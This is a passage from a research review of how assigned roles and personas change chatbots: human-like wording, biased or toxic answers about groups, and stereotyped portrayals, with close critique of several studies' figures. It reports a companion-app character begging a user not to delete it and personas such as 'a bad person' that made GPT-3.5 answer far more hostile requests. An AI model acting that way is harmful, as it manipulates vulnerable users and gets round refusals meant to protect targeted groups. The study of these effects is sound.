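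Human-like behaviour was most frequent overall when the user wanted friendship, and life coaching also had high rates. The openings in all four uses came from the same 120 questions, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But the experiment varied the purpose of the conversation, and no system prompt told the chatbot "You are a friend" or "You are a life coach". In one friendship scenario, the user wanted to explore becoming friends with the chatbot. The higher rates could therefore be a response to a friendly user, and a chatbot assigned the role of friend might behave differently when the user only wants help with a train timetable.

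The result supports Maeda and Quan-Haase's 2024 suggestion that users can draw a chatbot into a social role without writing a role prompt. It can't show what a developer adds by writing one.

### Does human-like wording build up?

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the conversations that contained the behaviour first showed it after the opening turn. Ibrahim and colleagues rightly conclude that a test with only one question and one reply would miss much of this behaviour. The figure doesn't establish that chatbots become more human-like as they talk.

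Suppose that a behaviour has the same independent chance p of appearing in each of five turns. Among conversations in which it appears at all, the share that show it in the first turn is

p / (1 − (1 − p)⁵)

If a behaviour has a 10% chance of appearing in each turn, 24% of its first appearances come in the first turn and 76% come later, even though it never becomes more likely. Most first appearances come after the first turn for any behaviour with a chance below about 48% per turn. Most human-like behaviours were rarer than that, so one would expect them to first appear late simply because there are four later turns.

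Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a message with human-like behaviour was more likely to follow another such message, especially for rarer behaviours such as claims to have a body. This could mean that the chatbot continues a pattern once it has started. But differences between conversations could produce the same clustering, because the simulated users had instructions to keep to their opening question. For example, a conversation that began with childhood games would keep inviting invented memories, while one about asking for advice would not.

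### Whether people notice

To check that the behaviours matter to real people, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 adults talk to Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. A system prompt told Gemini to show many human-like behaviours to 565 of them and few to the other 536. Participants then rated how human-like the chatbot was on a standard questionnaire. On a five-point scale, the average rating was 4 in the first group and 3.25 in the second.

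Based on the reported test statistic, if one participant is drawn at random from each group, the one who talked to the more human-like version gives the higher rating about 71% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance.

The participants also wrote a short description of the chatbot. A program called AnthroScore estimated whether a human pronoun ("she") or a non-human one ("it") would fit better in place of the chatbot's name. For a typical description, the human pronoun was about four times as likely as the non-human one in the more human-like group, and three times as likely in the other. The difference was statistically significant but small: a random description from the more human-like group would score higher than a random one from the other group only about 52% of the time. The wording clearly affected what people said when asked about human-likeness, but had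 a much weaker effect on how they described the chatbot in their own words.

Because the prompts asked for many or few human-like behaviours, the experiment shows how people respond to human-like wording, not how much of it a nurse or tutor role would produce. Gemini did show substantially fewer of these behaviours when prompted to limit them than when given no special instruction, so a developer who doesn't want a tutor chatbot to claim it had a childhood could try adding a similar instruction to the role prompt.

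### Newer models and persistent users

All four chatbots in AnthroBench date from 2024, and later work has reused only parts of the test. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies AnthroBench's 13 judge-labelled behaviours to conversations in which simulated users disclose personal matters. It uses three different judges, so its rates would not be directly comparable with AnthroBench's.

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models under more pressure. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users: a student, a married writer, a lawyer with children and a recently widowed retiree. Each began with an ordinary request, such as help with homework. In some conversations, the user gradually treated the chatbot as more human, grew more attached to it or let it make more decisions. In others, the user did all three, and in a control condition they did none of them. The eight tested models included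 GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the conversations lasted up to 12 turns.

Two LLM judges scored how far each reply resisted or accepted the user's approach. This differs from counting human-like phrases, because a chatbot that warmly explains that it cannot replace friends uses plenty of human-like language but still resists the relationship. According to the main judge, all eight models became more accepting of human attributes and of attachment when the user pressed for them. Six showed a significant overall increase in acceptance when the user combined all the approaches.

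The two judges reached different conclusions on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons, and in seven of those they disagreed about the direction of the effect. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 across all 800 conversations, but much of that came from agreement about which models were more accepting in general. Within a single model, where the comparisons with the control condition were made, the average correlation was only 0.47. Singh and colleagues therefore treat the ranking of the models as their firm result and the size of each effect as specific to the judge.

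Models from the same company behaved much more alike than models from different companies. The researchers attribute this to choices such as how the models are trained after the initial stage. A friend role that produces little human-like language in one company's chatbot may produce much more in another's.

*CoMPASS*, like AnthroBench, changed the user's behaviour, not the chatbot's role. In practice the two interact. A chatbot in the role of a friend may open more warmly, the user may answer in kind, and the chatbot's next reply may be warmer still. Experiments that fix the user's messages measure the direct effect of the role, while those that let the conversation develop also include the effect of the user's changing replies.

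### Companion apps

Some products combine the role, the user's wishes and a human-like design. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps in November 2025. A researcher followed a script through each app, setting up an account, using the free features and then paying for a subscription. The researchers recorded the screen and marked every instance they saw of anthropomorphism, stereotyping, sexual content, manipulative design and poor performance. For the last two stages, two people marked each recording separately and then compared notes.

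Of the 575 marked instances, 171 were anthropomorphic. The most common type (36%) implied that the character had inner states such as emotions or hunger. Another 46 instances presented the character as able to act in the physical world, for example by going out for coffee with the user. The characters often claimed a connection with the user very early. When the researcher said they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character begged them not to go and said it would miss them.

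Only 84 of the anthropomorphic instances came from text the model generated. The researchers could not determine the source of 20, and the other 67 came from the interface. Replika, for instance, shows an animated character in a furnished room and keeps a "diary" of what it supposedly did while the user was away. A study that analysed only the conversation would miss much of what makes such an app seem human.

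The audit also recorded stereotypes and sexual content, making it one of the few studies of both human-likeness and bias in the same products.

| App | Anthropomorphism | Stereotypes | Objectification and erotica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradot | 58 | 9 | 4 |
| Replika | 51 | 2 | 0 |
| Nomi | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| HiWaifu | 19 | 1 | 2 |
| Linky | 18 | 9 | 24 |

The apps made stereotyped assumptions about the user and also portrayed characters in stereotyped ways. Paradot offered few or no body types outside conventional ideals of beauty and charged more for white skin tones than for others. Linky showed women in revealing clothes struggling to lift heavy objects. The test accounts belonged to a man looking for female characters, which may have affected what the apps displayed, although some of this content appeared before the researcher stated a preference.

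Anthropomorphism and stereotyping did not always occur together. Replika had nearly three times as many anthropomorphic instances as Linky, but far fewer stereotypes and no sexual content. Paradot had a lot of both. Five apps are too few to estimate a relationship, and the counts come from one scripted tour, so an app with more screens could have higher counts. Still, Replika's results suggest that a developer can make a character very human-like without filling the app with stereotypes.

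Rauh and colleagues did not compare the apps with the same models in a neutral role, and they caution that their observations are not a systematic test of the models. The audit shows what a new user of a companion product sees, but it cannot separate the effect of telling a model to be a girlfriend or a friend from the effects of the avatar, the diary and the company's own training.

### Is role play the problem or the remedy?

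Some philosophers and computer scientists think the idea of role play can keep people from treating chatbots as human. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) called it an "antidote to anthropomorphism" in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They note that the text a model continues usually describes a character, such as a helpful assistant, so the most plausible continuation is what that character would say. People can therefore say that the character wants or believes something, as they would about Hamlet, without attributing wants or beliefs to the model.

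Shanahan and colleagues' best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks several yes-or-no questions and then gives up. The chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. A person would have chosen one object at the start, but the model picks one only when it has to name it. They argue that the model's character also takes shape during the conversation, more like a part an actor improvises than one scripted in advance.

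Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2025) argue the opposite in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, that playing along with a chatbot's role leads people to credit it with abilities it lacks. Their human example is an entomology teacher who also plays the clarinet. The school assigns him a course on the history of music, a subject he knows little about. His confidence, his musical experience and his students' trust together make him seem like an expert.

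Ferrario and colleagues argue that a chatbot can give users the impression that it has a human expert's understanding. For example, it correctly answers a question about ants and termites, and the user remarks that it "understood" the difference. At first this is just a convenient way of speaking, but after more good answers the user begins to think the chatbot understands insects as an entomologist does, and relies on its advice for that reason. Ferrario and colleagues propose that designers make a system's abilities and limits clearer and add deliberate friction to interrupt this process.

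The two papers use "role play" for different things. Shanahan and colleagues recommend it as a description for people who are thinking about chatbots. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) later wrote that this framing lets us use human terms about models "with a degree of impunity". Ferrario and colleagues are concerned with people who are in the middle of a conversation with a chatbot and may not be thinking about the role it is playing. Shanahan and colleagues also warned in 2023 that naive or vulnerable users who see human feelings in a chatbot are open to manipulation, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

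Whether a role makes a chatbot sound more human depends partly on who assigned it. A person who types "You are an entomologist" has at least a reminder that the expertise is a performance. When a company sells an app as a knowledgeable medical adviser, the user never sees the instruction that assigns the role. Ferrario and colleagues compare this user to an audience member, who may mistake a fluent performance for real competence.

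The twenty-questions example and research on models' internal states bear on whether role play accurately describes what models do, but counts of human-like phrases cannot settle it. The claim about users requires evidence from users, and neither paper reports an experiment with them. The finding that models disclose being AI less often under professional personas supports one step in the argument by Ferrario and colleagues, because a role can remove a reminder that the speaker is a machine. The disclosure study did not measure whether people then trust the advice too much.

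The closest evidence about users comes from AnthroBench, whose participants knew they were talking to a chatbot. Those who got the more human-like version still rated it as more human, so knowing that the speaker is a machine doesn't alone cancel the effect of its wording. But nobody had explained role play to the participants, so the proposed remedy remains untested.

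## Do chatbots in a role give more biased answers about other groups?

Chatbots in a role give more biased answers about other people when the questions invite prejudice. In the largest experiment on the subject, ten models gave biased answers about a third more often with a role than without one. However, the researchers had chosen roles and questions likely to provoke such answers. In experiments with more ordinary tasks, roles increased bias, reduced it or made no measurable difference.

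### Questions that invite prejudice

The large experiment used BiasLens, the fairness test with the repeat trials described above. Li and colleagues started with 11 attributes, including age, body, culture, gender, occupation, race and religion. For each, they asked GPT-4o to list 50 social groups that might be especially likely to discriminate against others. The resulting 550 roles include police officers, architects, tall people, millennials, Muslim imams and survivors of forced labour.

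GPT-4o then wrote 60 questions for each role to draw out that role's prejudices. Li and colleagues removed 136 that still contained placeholders such as "Group A", leaving 32,864 questions of three types.

| Question type | Example | Answer counted as biased |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is one named group smarter than another? | "Yes" |
| Multiple choice | Do Asian or European architects produce more functional designs? | Either group, instead of "I cannot make any choice" |
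| Open "why" | Why do you, a police officer, believe that people with tattoos are often in gangs? | Any answer that most of three LLM judges find unfair |

Each of the ten models answered every question three times, and the majority verdict counted.

GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B both declined to choose when given the question about architects without a role. When the prompt included "Suppose you are an Architect", GPT-4o-mini chose the Asian architects and Llama chose the European ones, each in all three attempts.

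BiasLens counts both answers as biased, although they favour opposite groups. The totals therefore show how often models ranked groups of people, but not whether they tended to rank any particular group lower. The role may simply have made the models more likely to state an opinion, since architects usually have views on design. A user who reads that European architects produce more functional buildings still gets an unfounded ranking by ethnicity.

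### Taking the role away

With assigned roles, the ten models gave 107,580 biased answers out of 328,640, or 32.7%. When Li and colleagues repeated the test without roles, the total fell to 81,497, or 24.8%. The number of biased answers fell by a statistically significant amount for every model, from 14.5% for Mistral 7B to 36.2% for Llama 3 70B, with an average of 23.8%.

Most of the bias therefore did not depend on the role. The wording of the questions clearly matters too, because 14.0% of the questions that produced a biased result in any model did so in all ten models. The effect of the role also varied by question type, based on percentages calculated from the published totals.

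| Question type | Biased with a role (%) | Biased without a role (%) | Models with more bias when the role was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4 of 10 |
| Multiple choice | 42.4 | 32.4 | 0 of 10 |
| Open "why" | 49.7 | 36.2 | 0 of 10 |

On yes/no questions, DeepSeek-V2.5 gave 412 biased answers without a role and 209 with one. Qwen1.5 110B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B also gave more biased answers without a role. The overall increase in biased answers with a role comes almost entirely from the other two question types.

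Li and colleagues conclude that role-playing can introduce additional bias. Their comparison supports this for the prompts they used, but it cannot show which part of the prompt was responsible because it has no neutral-role control, such as "Suppose you are a person". The word "architect" might have activated associations about architects, or the instruction to imagine being anyone might have weakened the assistant's tendency to decline to choose.

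The counts also don't measure how often chatbots give biased answers in everyday use, because a chatbot that a company deploys as an architect will mostly get questions about buildings. Li and colleagues defend the artificial prompts by arguing that real role prompts are often proprietary and cover too few groups. They also had two fairness researchers rate a sample of the questions, and both rated 92.8% as highly relevant to the role and 96.4% as very clear. These ratings show that the questions make sense, but they don't show whether users ask them.

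### Errors in the answer key

The same two researchers, with a third to settle disagreements, checked whether BiasLens marks answers correctly. They agreed that "no" was the unbiased answer to 94.6% of the sampled yes/no questions. The option that BiasLens treats as unbiased was correct for 94.4% of the multiple-choice questions.

These rates are high, but about 5.4% of yes/no questions still have a wrong or doubtful key, and the models gave "biased" answers to only 6.2%. A perfectly fair model that answered "yes" wherever that was fair could score almost as badly as the tested models. The yes/no results are therefore weak evidence of bias. The multiple-choice results are much stronger evidence, because a biased rate of 42.4% is far above the key's error rate.

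On "why" questions, the LLM judges agreed with people 80.7% of the time. Li and colleagues report that the judges missed only 2.6% of biased answers, so in at least 16.7% of the sample they must have found bias where people found none. If the same error rate applies to the whole experiment, the share of "why" answers given in a role that were biased was closer to a third than to a half. Roles could still have increased bias, since the judges may have been equally strict about answers given without a role, but people checked only answers given in a role.

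This method was still clearly better than an earlier one, which looked for phrases such as "because" and "due to". The earlier method matched the human verdicts only 60.4% of the time and missed 12.0% of biased answers. Some cases are also hard for people to judge. One answer called younger clients "more adaptable" but ended by endorsing equal treatment. Two researchers disagreed about whether it was biased, and a third decided that it was, because it implied that older clients adapt less well. The researchers did not count an answer as biased merely for acknowledging that society treats groups unequally.

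The publication also contains some mistakes:

- Li and colleagues write that GPT-4o-mini, which served as the judge, was not one of the tested models, but it was. It doesn't seem to have favoured itself, since it had the second-highest number of biased "why" answers, but the risk of self-evaluation remains.
- Qwen1.5 110B and DeepSeek-V2.5 have identical counts for roles based on the body (9, 486 and 644 for the three question types). The 486 is in line with DeepSeek's other multiple-choice counts but far above Qwen's, which suggests a copying error. If so, Qwen's total is probably several hundred too high, and its reduction of 27.9% should be nearer 23%.
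- The average number of biased answers per model for each attribute is too high, because the published figures equal the totals divided by six instead of ten. The correct average for cultural roles is 1,263, not 2,105.

None of these mistakes reverses the main result or changes the order of the attributes. Roles based on culture and race had the most biased answers, at about 42% of their questions, and roles based on gender had the fewest, at about 27%. But GPT-4o wrote different questions for each role, so the roles with the most biased answers may simply have received more provocative questions.

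### ChatGPT as a bad person

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment, included a neutral role, which BiasLens lacks. It assigned 90 personas to GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023. Most were public figures, such as Muhammad Ali and Steve Jobs, and others were ordinary names or simple characters such as "a bad person". The system prompt told the model to speak exactly like the persona.

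The researchers then asked the model about more than 120 subjects, including countries, religions, races and professions. Their main results come from hostile requests such as "Say something bad about" a group. They scored replies with Perspective API, a service that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1, and recorded how often the model answered instead of refusing.

| Persona | Toxicity | Requests answered (%) |
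|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96 |
| Businesspeople (average) | 0.15 | 52 |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 86 |

When told to be "a normal person", the model answered almost three times as many hostile requests as it did without a persona, although its toxicity was only slightly higher. Merely giving the model a persona seems to have made it less likely to refuse. Changing "normal" to "bad" raised toxicity from 0.14 to 0.62. Businessperson personas were hardly more toxic than "a normal person", so comparing them only with the model without a persona would have exaggerated the effect of their profession.

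Deshpande and colleagues made each request five times and kept the score of the most toxic reply, so their toxicity scores are higher than those of typical replies. If a persona has a 20% chance of giving a toxic reply each time, at least one of five replies will be toxic 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). When the model instead completed each phrase from an existing collection once, toxicity was 0.09 without a persona and only 0.16 for dictators, but still 0.42 for "a bad person".

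### Ordinary tasks and newer models

Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, tested more recent models, but not as a direct replication. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 descriptions of a personality high or low in one of six traits, such as agreeableness or honesty. The models then continued Wikipedia-style sentences about people from different groups. A toxicity classifier flagged almost none of the continuations. This may be because the models are safer, but the request was also far less hostile than "Say something bad about" a group.

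The researchers also used questions that don't contain enough information to answer. For example, a question might mention a rich neighbour and a poor one and ask which of them stole a bicycle. The correct answer is always "unknown". The bias score is

100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2s − 1)

where s is the share of wrong answers that fit the stereotype. If a model gets 30% of the questions wrong and 80% of those errors blame the stereotyped person, the score is 18. If the errors are evenly split, the score is 0. A model that picked either neighbour at random would therefore look unbiased here, whereas BiasLens would count every choice as biased.

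Without a persona, GPT-4o-mini had a bias score of 0 for gender, race and sexual orientation, but 70.0 for physical appearance and 46.7 for socio-economic status. None of the 12 personalities consistently reduced bias across the models. A persona low in honesty and humility raised Llama's scores for physical appearance and socio-economic status to 100, the maximum. The published scores are consistent with only about 30 questions per category. If so, one changed answer could shift a score by more than three points.

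For the continued sentences, Feng and colleagues separated changes in tone from changes in how groups compare. Suppose a model's sentences about three groups have average positivity scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so the average gap between pairs of groups is 0.13. A cheerful persona that adds 0.2 to every score makes the text sound more positive but doesn't change the gap.

The personas often changed the tone in this way, but the gap did not change significantly in most of the 144 combinations of model, personality and type of group. Among the exceptions, some personalities in GPT-4o-mini narrowed the gap between racial groups by about 0.1, while others widened the gap between religious groups by about the same amount. Feng and colleagues warn that results for abstract personality traits may not apply to personas with a name, gender or other social attributes.

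*When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) compared the fictional people that models generated with no role and in the role of an expert in user-experience research. The role made no statistically significant difference on any dimension of bias, and the patterns of bias were largely the same. Unlike the roles in BiasLens, this one gives a model no particular reason to express prejudice.

In another experiment, the effect depended on the model. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) tested whether role prompting reduces bias against African American English, measured as the gap between bias scores for that dialect and for Standard American English. A role reduced the gap from 2.03 to 0.67 points in Claude Haiku but increased it from 1.19 to 1.47 in Llama 3.2. In Phi-4 Mini, the gap barely changed (0.25 without a role and 0.29 with one).

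### Abstract words as a sign of stereotyping

An answer can also stereotype people without insulting or ranking them. Consider two sentences about a German called Lena:

- "Lena is punctual."
- "Lena reached the platform ten minutes before her train."

The first sentence turns one event into a lasting trait, while the second describes only the event. Psychologists have found that people tend to use more abstract language when someone's behaviour fits a stereotype and more concrete language when it doesn't, which is called linguistic expectancy bias. A writer who expects Germans to be punctual is more likely to choose the first sentence for Lena, but might choose the second if she came from a country with a reputation for lateness.

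Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, used this idea to test six open models, three Llama and three Qwen. They collected 710 pairs of a group and an attribute from Reddit comments in which people named a stereotype that was true of themselves. For each pair, the models wrote a short text about a group member with that attribute, such as a German who is always on time. They also wrote about members who lacked the attribute and members with a random one, such as a German who hates mice.

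The models wrote these texts as an AI assistant and as 11 personas, seven political (such as a conservative or an anarchist) and four generational (such as a Baby Boomer). The comparison prompt began "You are an AI assistant". Assigning an identity here too is a better control than removing the role, because the prompts then differ only in who the model is told to be.

The researchers measured abstraction in three ways. They averaged the concreteness of the words, using dictionaries in which people had rated words from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete). They measured how specific the nouns and adjectives were ("poodle" is more specific than "dog"). They also counted negations, which people use more often when describing someone who defies a stereotype. The table gives the average concreteness of the texts about stereotyped attributes.

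| Model | AI assistant | Political personas | Generational personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.07 | 3.02 | 3.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.05 | 2.94 | 3.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.00 | 2.84 | 3.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2.86 | 2.79 | 2.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.01 | 2.97 | 3.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.99 | 2.95 | 2.98 |

All six models wrote slightly more abstractly with a political persona than as the assistant, but the largest average difference was 0.16 on a scale from 1 to 5. Specificity hardly changed, and the models rarely used negations unless the prompt contained one. Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that personas made no meaningful difference to abstraction and that all the texts were abstract enough to convey stereotypes.

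The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. If abstraction is a sign of stereotyping in these texts, a German with a stereotyped attribute, such as being punctual, should get a more abstract description than one with a random attribute, such as hating mice. But when Llama 3.1 70B wrote as the assistant, the average concreteness of its descriptions was 3.00 for stereotyped attributes and 3.04 for random ones. Sommerauer and colleagues interpret this similarity to mean that the models stereotype everyone. It could equally mean that models write every short character sketch in the same general style, and if so, the measure cannot detect stereotyping here.

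The Reddit comments aren't a clear standard either. They contain open stereotypes, yet their average concreteness was 3.35, higher than any model's. The difference may come from the type of text, since people were writing brief comments about themselves while the models were describing strangers.

The researchers also tested whether a persona describes its own group differently, as psychological theory predicts people will. A model in the role of a millennial described millennials no less abstractly than models in the other generational roles did. Only 43 of the collected stereotypes concerned age, so this test used few texts.

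The personas did change what the models wrote. In a manual comparison of texts by the two largest models, the persona texts about stereotyped attributes scored an average of 2.7 for similarity to the assistant's texts, on a scale from 1 (different) to 5 (the same). All the texts were positive in tone, but some repeated familiar ideas, such as the resilience of marginalised people. A toxicity classifier would probably not flag such praise.

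Roles sometimes also made a model refuse more often. Llama 3.1 8B refused prompts on 6 of the stereotyped pairs as an assistant, 49 as a conservative, 48 as a Baby Boomer and only 2 as a centrist. It may have refused more often as a conservative or Baby Boomer because it associates conservatives and older people with offensive statements.

### Acting or bias?

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot to voice a racist landlord, and the character insults an immigrant tenant. The chatbot is doing what the novelist requested. Now suppose a letting agency tells a chatbot, "You are an experienced landlord", and asks it to rank applicants. If it ranks an immigrant last despite an equal record, it has added a prejudice that the agency didn't request. Only the second response shows that the model treats prejudice as part of being a landlord.

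BiasLens mixes these two situations. When a model playing a police officer is asked why it believes that tattooed people join gangs, the belief is already part of the role, so a model that explains it may be playing the part it was given. An architect, by contrast, doesn't need a view on whether Asians or Europeans design better buildings. Li and colleagues don't separate the two cases, partly because they also want to know whether models reinforce stereotypes about the roles themselves. A model that portrayed every police officer as prejudiced would be unfair to police officers, even if the portrayals were vivid.

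Deshpande and colleagues found that some groups, including certain races, received about three times as much toxicity as others regardless of the persona. If the model were only acting, its targets should change with the character, because dictators and journalists from different countries and periods should have different enemies. The pattern suggests associations in the model that don't come from any particular character.

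Chatbots' role-played responses can also be compared with what real people write. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) compared simulated cyberbullying conversations with real ones. In every model tested, bullies and their supporters wrote more toxic messages than victims did, as in the real conversations. But GPT made every role too mild, with an average error of 0.16 on the toxicity score, while Grok made the conversations too toxic, with a similar average error of 0.18.

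Models can also be too kind when they answer surveys in a role. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models personas based on survey respondents and compared their answers with those of real people. The models leaned slightly towards kinder and more socially approved answers, especially on questions about avoiding harm. The researchers then rewrote the personas of three models to be selfish, antisocial and tolerant of harm. Even with these personas, the models answered questions about social approval, helping others and avoiding harm at least as kindly as the average real respondent.

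This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the toxic personas reported in 2023, because the tasks were very different. Deshpande and colleagues asked for abuse, whereas the survey questions were about attitudes. A model can write an insult on request and still not choose the answers a callous person would choose.

Research on fiction supports this distinction. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. An LLM judge deducted points for inconsistencies with each character's described traits, according to their severity.

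| Type of character | Average fidelity score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

Performance dropped most between flawed but good characters and egoists, so selfishness alone was enough to make a character harder to play. Models did especially badly with deceitful and manipulative characters, often replacing subtle scheming with open aggression. High toxicity is therefore not evidence that a model plays a character well, since a villain who shouts insults may be both more toxic and less faithful to the role than one who flatters his victim.

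A tester could also ask for a fair-minded version of the same role, such as "You are a fair-minded police officer." If the biased answers disappear, the model can play the role without prejudice and was adding it to the plain role by default. If they remain, they are hard to explain as acting, because the prompt asks for the opposite. In the 2023 experiment, "a good person" produced low toxicity, which suggests that such wording can help, but that character had no occupation.

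### When the difference matters

The difference matters most when people use a model to simulate others. Researchers who want to predict how a community will react to a new refugee hostel need simulated residents who are as hostile as the real ones, or they will underestimate the opposition. A company training staff to handle abusive customers has a similar need.

Li, Wang and colleagues offer these users a correction. They ask the model the same question as the assigned persona and as a neutral "survey respondent", and then reduce the influence of the neutral answer. If P(a | persona) is the probability of answer a in the assigned role, the corrected probability is proportional to

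P(a | persona) / P(a | neutral)^α

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a selfish persona gives the harsher one 10% of the time while the neutral respondent gives it 5%. The corrected probability of the harsher answer is 33% with α at 0.5 and 68% with α at 1. In one of the tested models, an α of about 0.5 brought all the measured attitudes close to those of real people, but an α of 1 pushed several of them too far. The correction is designed to make some answers less kind, so it would be a poor choice for a chatbot that advises the public.

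When a chatbot helps to make a decision, the distinction does little to protect the person affected. An applicant who is unfairly refused a flat is no better off if the model was accurately portraying a typical landlord. Real landlords may well discriminate, but an agency that uses a chatbot to rank applicants has no legitimate reason to copy that behaviour. The relevant standard for such uses is fair treatment rather than resemblance to the people who usually do the job.

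The novelist also knows that the racist landlord is a character, but a tenant who uses the agency's chatbot may take its remarks about immigrants as the agency's own view. Personas of real people carry a further risk. When GPT-3.5 Turbo played Steve Jobs, it called the European Union a "bureaucratic nightmare" in words Jobs never spoke. Deshpande and colleagues warn that such output may defame the person it imitates, and a reader who sees it without the prompt cannot know that a chatbot invented it.

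## Do chatbots play people as stereotypes?

Chatbots often play people as stereotypes. When researchers compared simulated people with real members of the same groups, the models usually made the groups too different from each other and their members too alike. This bias is in how the model portrays the person it is told to be, regardless of what that person says about others.

A portrayal can go wrong in three ways. Suppose a bank has a chatbot play 100 women aged 70 and asks each one about online banking. Suppose also that 60% of real women that age like it and 40% don't.

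| Fault | What the simulated women say | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong average | Only 15 of them like online banking | Compare the average answer with that of real members |
| Flattening | All 100 find it handy but a little worrying | Compare the variety of answers with that among real members |
| Marking | Most begin with "As a grandmother" | Look for words or themes that set the group apart from an unspecified person |

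One fault can occur without the others. If 60 of 100 simulated women liked online banking, and 60% of real women did too, the average would be right even if every simulated answer began with "As a grandmother".

### Identity where it is irrelevant

Two measures of marking date from 2023. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) built on the observation that writers tend to leave a dominant group's identity unstated and name everyone else's. A newspaper might call one man "a lawyer" and another "a Black lawyer". They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself" and collected 2,700 texts covering 15 combinations of race and gender. They searched these for words that distinguished each group. A word counted as distinctive of Asian women if it was significantly more common in the texts about them than in the texts about white people,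 and also more common than in the texts about men.

Given only a race and gender, GPT-4 described one Asian woman as having almond-shaped eyes full of "quiet strength" and irises that held the secrets of her ancestry. It described a white man as having pale skin that reddened when he forgot his sunscreen. Such a prompt strongly encourages this kind of writing, so comparing the models' texts with people's is more informative. In an earlier experiment, Black and white Americans had followed similar instructions to describe themselves. The models' texts contained more words from psychologists' lists of racial stereotypes than the people's did.

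However, the lists were a crude measure of stereotyping. The models used only the positive-sounding words on them, such as "tall" and "athletic", and GPT-3.5 used more of the words associated with Black people for its white characters than for its Black ones. A search for distinguishing words can find patterns that are not on any list, such as the ancestral secrets.

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) gave the characters a topic to discuss. GPT-4 kept to the subject when it wrote about computers and electronics as "a person", but as a nonbinary person it wrote about issues of identity instead.

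Their test first checks whether software can tell the character's answers from those of an unspecified person. If it can't, there is no caricature. If it can, the difference may still be reasonable, because some groups do hold different opinions. The test therefore also measures exaggeration, by placing the answer on a scale between an unspecified person's answer on the topic and the character's answer when the prompt gives no topic. If these three texts have the positions c, c(topic) and c(identity), the score is

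exaggeration = (c − c(topic)) / (c(identity) − c(topic))

Positions of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 give a score of 0.67, so the answer is two-thirds of the way to being purely about identity. GPT-4 caricatured most when it played political groups and marginalised racial groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. Lutz and colleagues observed OLMo switching away from English when it played Hispanic characters, which looks like an extreme case of marking.

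### Traits the prompt left out

Stereotypes can also enter through spill-over, a change in a trait that the role prompt did not mention. In their consistency experiment, Reusens and colleagues also recorded which way the unassigned traits leaned. In Qwen 2.5 32B, whose results were broadly similar to those of the other models, characters in every occupation except economist came across as extroverted. Sad characters were more introverted, less conscientious and less open to experience than happy ones, and more likely to seem to have an artistic job. Economically right-wing and socially authoritarian characters were less agreeable than their opposites.

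None of the prompts asked for these combinations. But Reusens and colleagues did not compare the characters with real people, so the introverted economist could be invented, exaggerated or roughly accurate.

*The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2025) measured how much a persona shifts a model's political answers. Eight models agreed or disagreed with the statements of the Political Compass Test, first without a persona and then as, for example, "a person of white ethnicity". On the economic scale, a model scores −1 if it always gives the left-wing answer and +1 if it always gives the right-wing answer. The paper treats the shift from the model's usual score, without a persona, as the stereotype. The last column below adds the shift to that usual score.

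| Model and persona | Usual score | Shift | Score in the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, white person | −0.81 | +0.61 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, person from the United States | −0.83 | +0.19 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-binary person | −0.62 | −0.38 | −1.00 |
| Llama 3.3, woman | −0.92 | −0.08 | −1.00 |
| Llama 3.3, man | −0.92 | 0.00 | −0.92 |

The published formula subtracts the scores in the opposite order, but that must be a mistake, because it would give Gemini an impossible score of −1.42 in the role of a white person.

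Löhr and colleagues describe the white persona's shift to the economic right as extreme, yet the persona remained left of centre. They also describe the Llama models as highly resistant to stereotyping, but Llama 3.3 had almost no room to move left, and a man who gives the left-wing answer to nearly every economic question is hardly a neutral portrait. A shift shows that the model associates an identity with certain politics, but not that the association is false. GPT-4.1 mini's shift to the right may have made its American more realistic, since the average American is probably well to the right of −0.83.

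The language of the test sometimes affected scores more than the persona did. Gemini 2.0 Flash's economic score hardly changed when the model was given the persona of a "French speaking person" (−0.01), but it moved 0.24 to the right when the test was in French.

### Gender in stories and profiles

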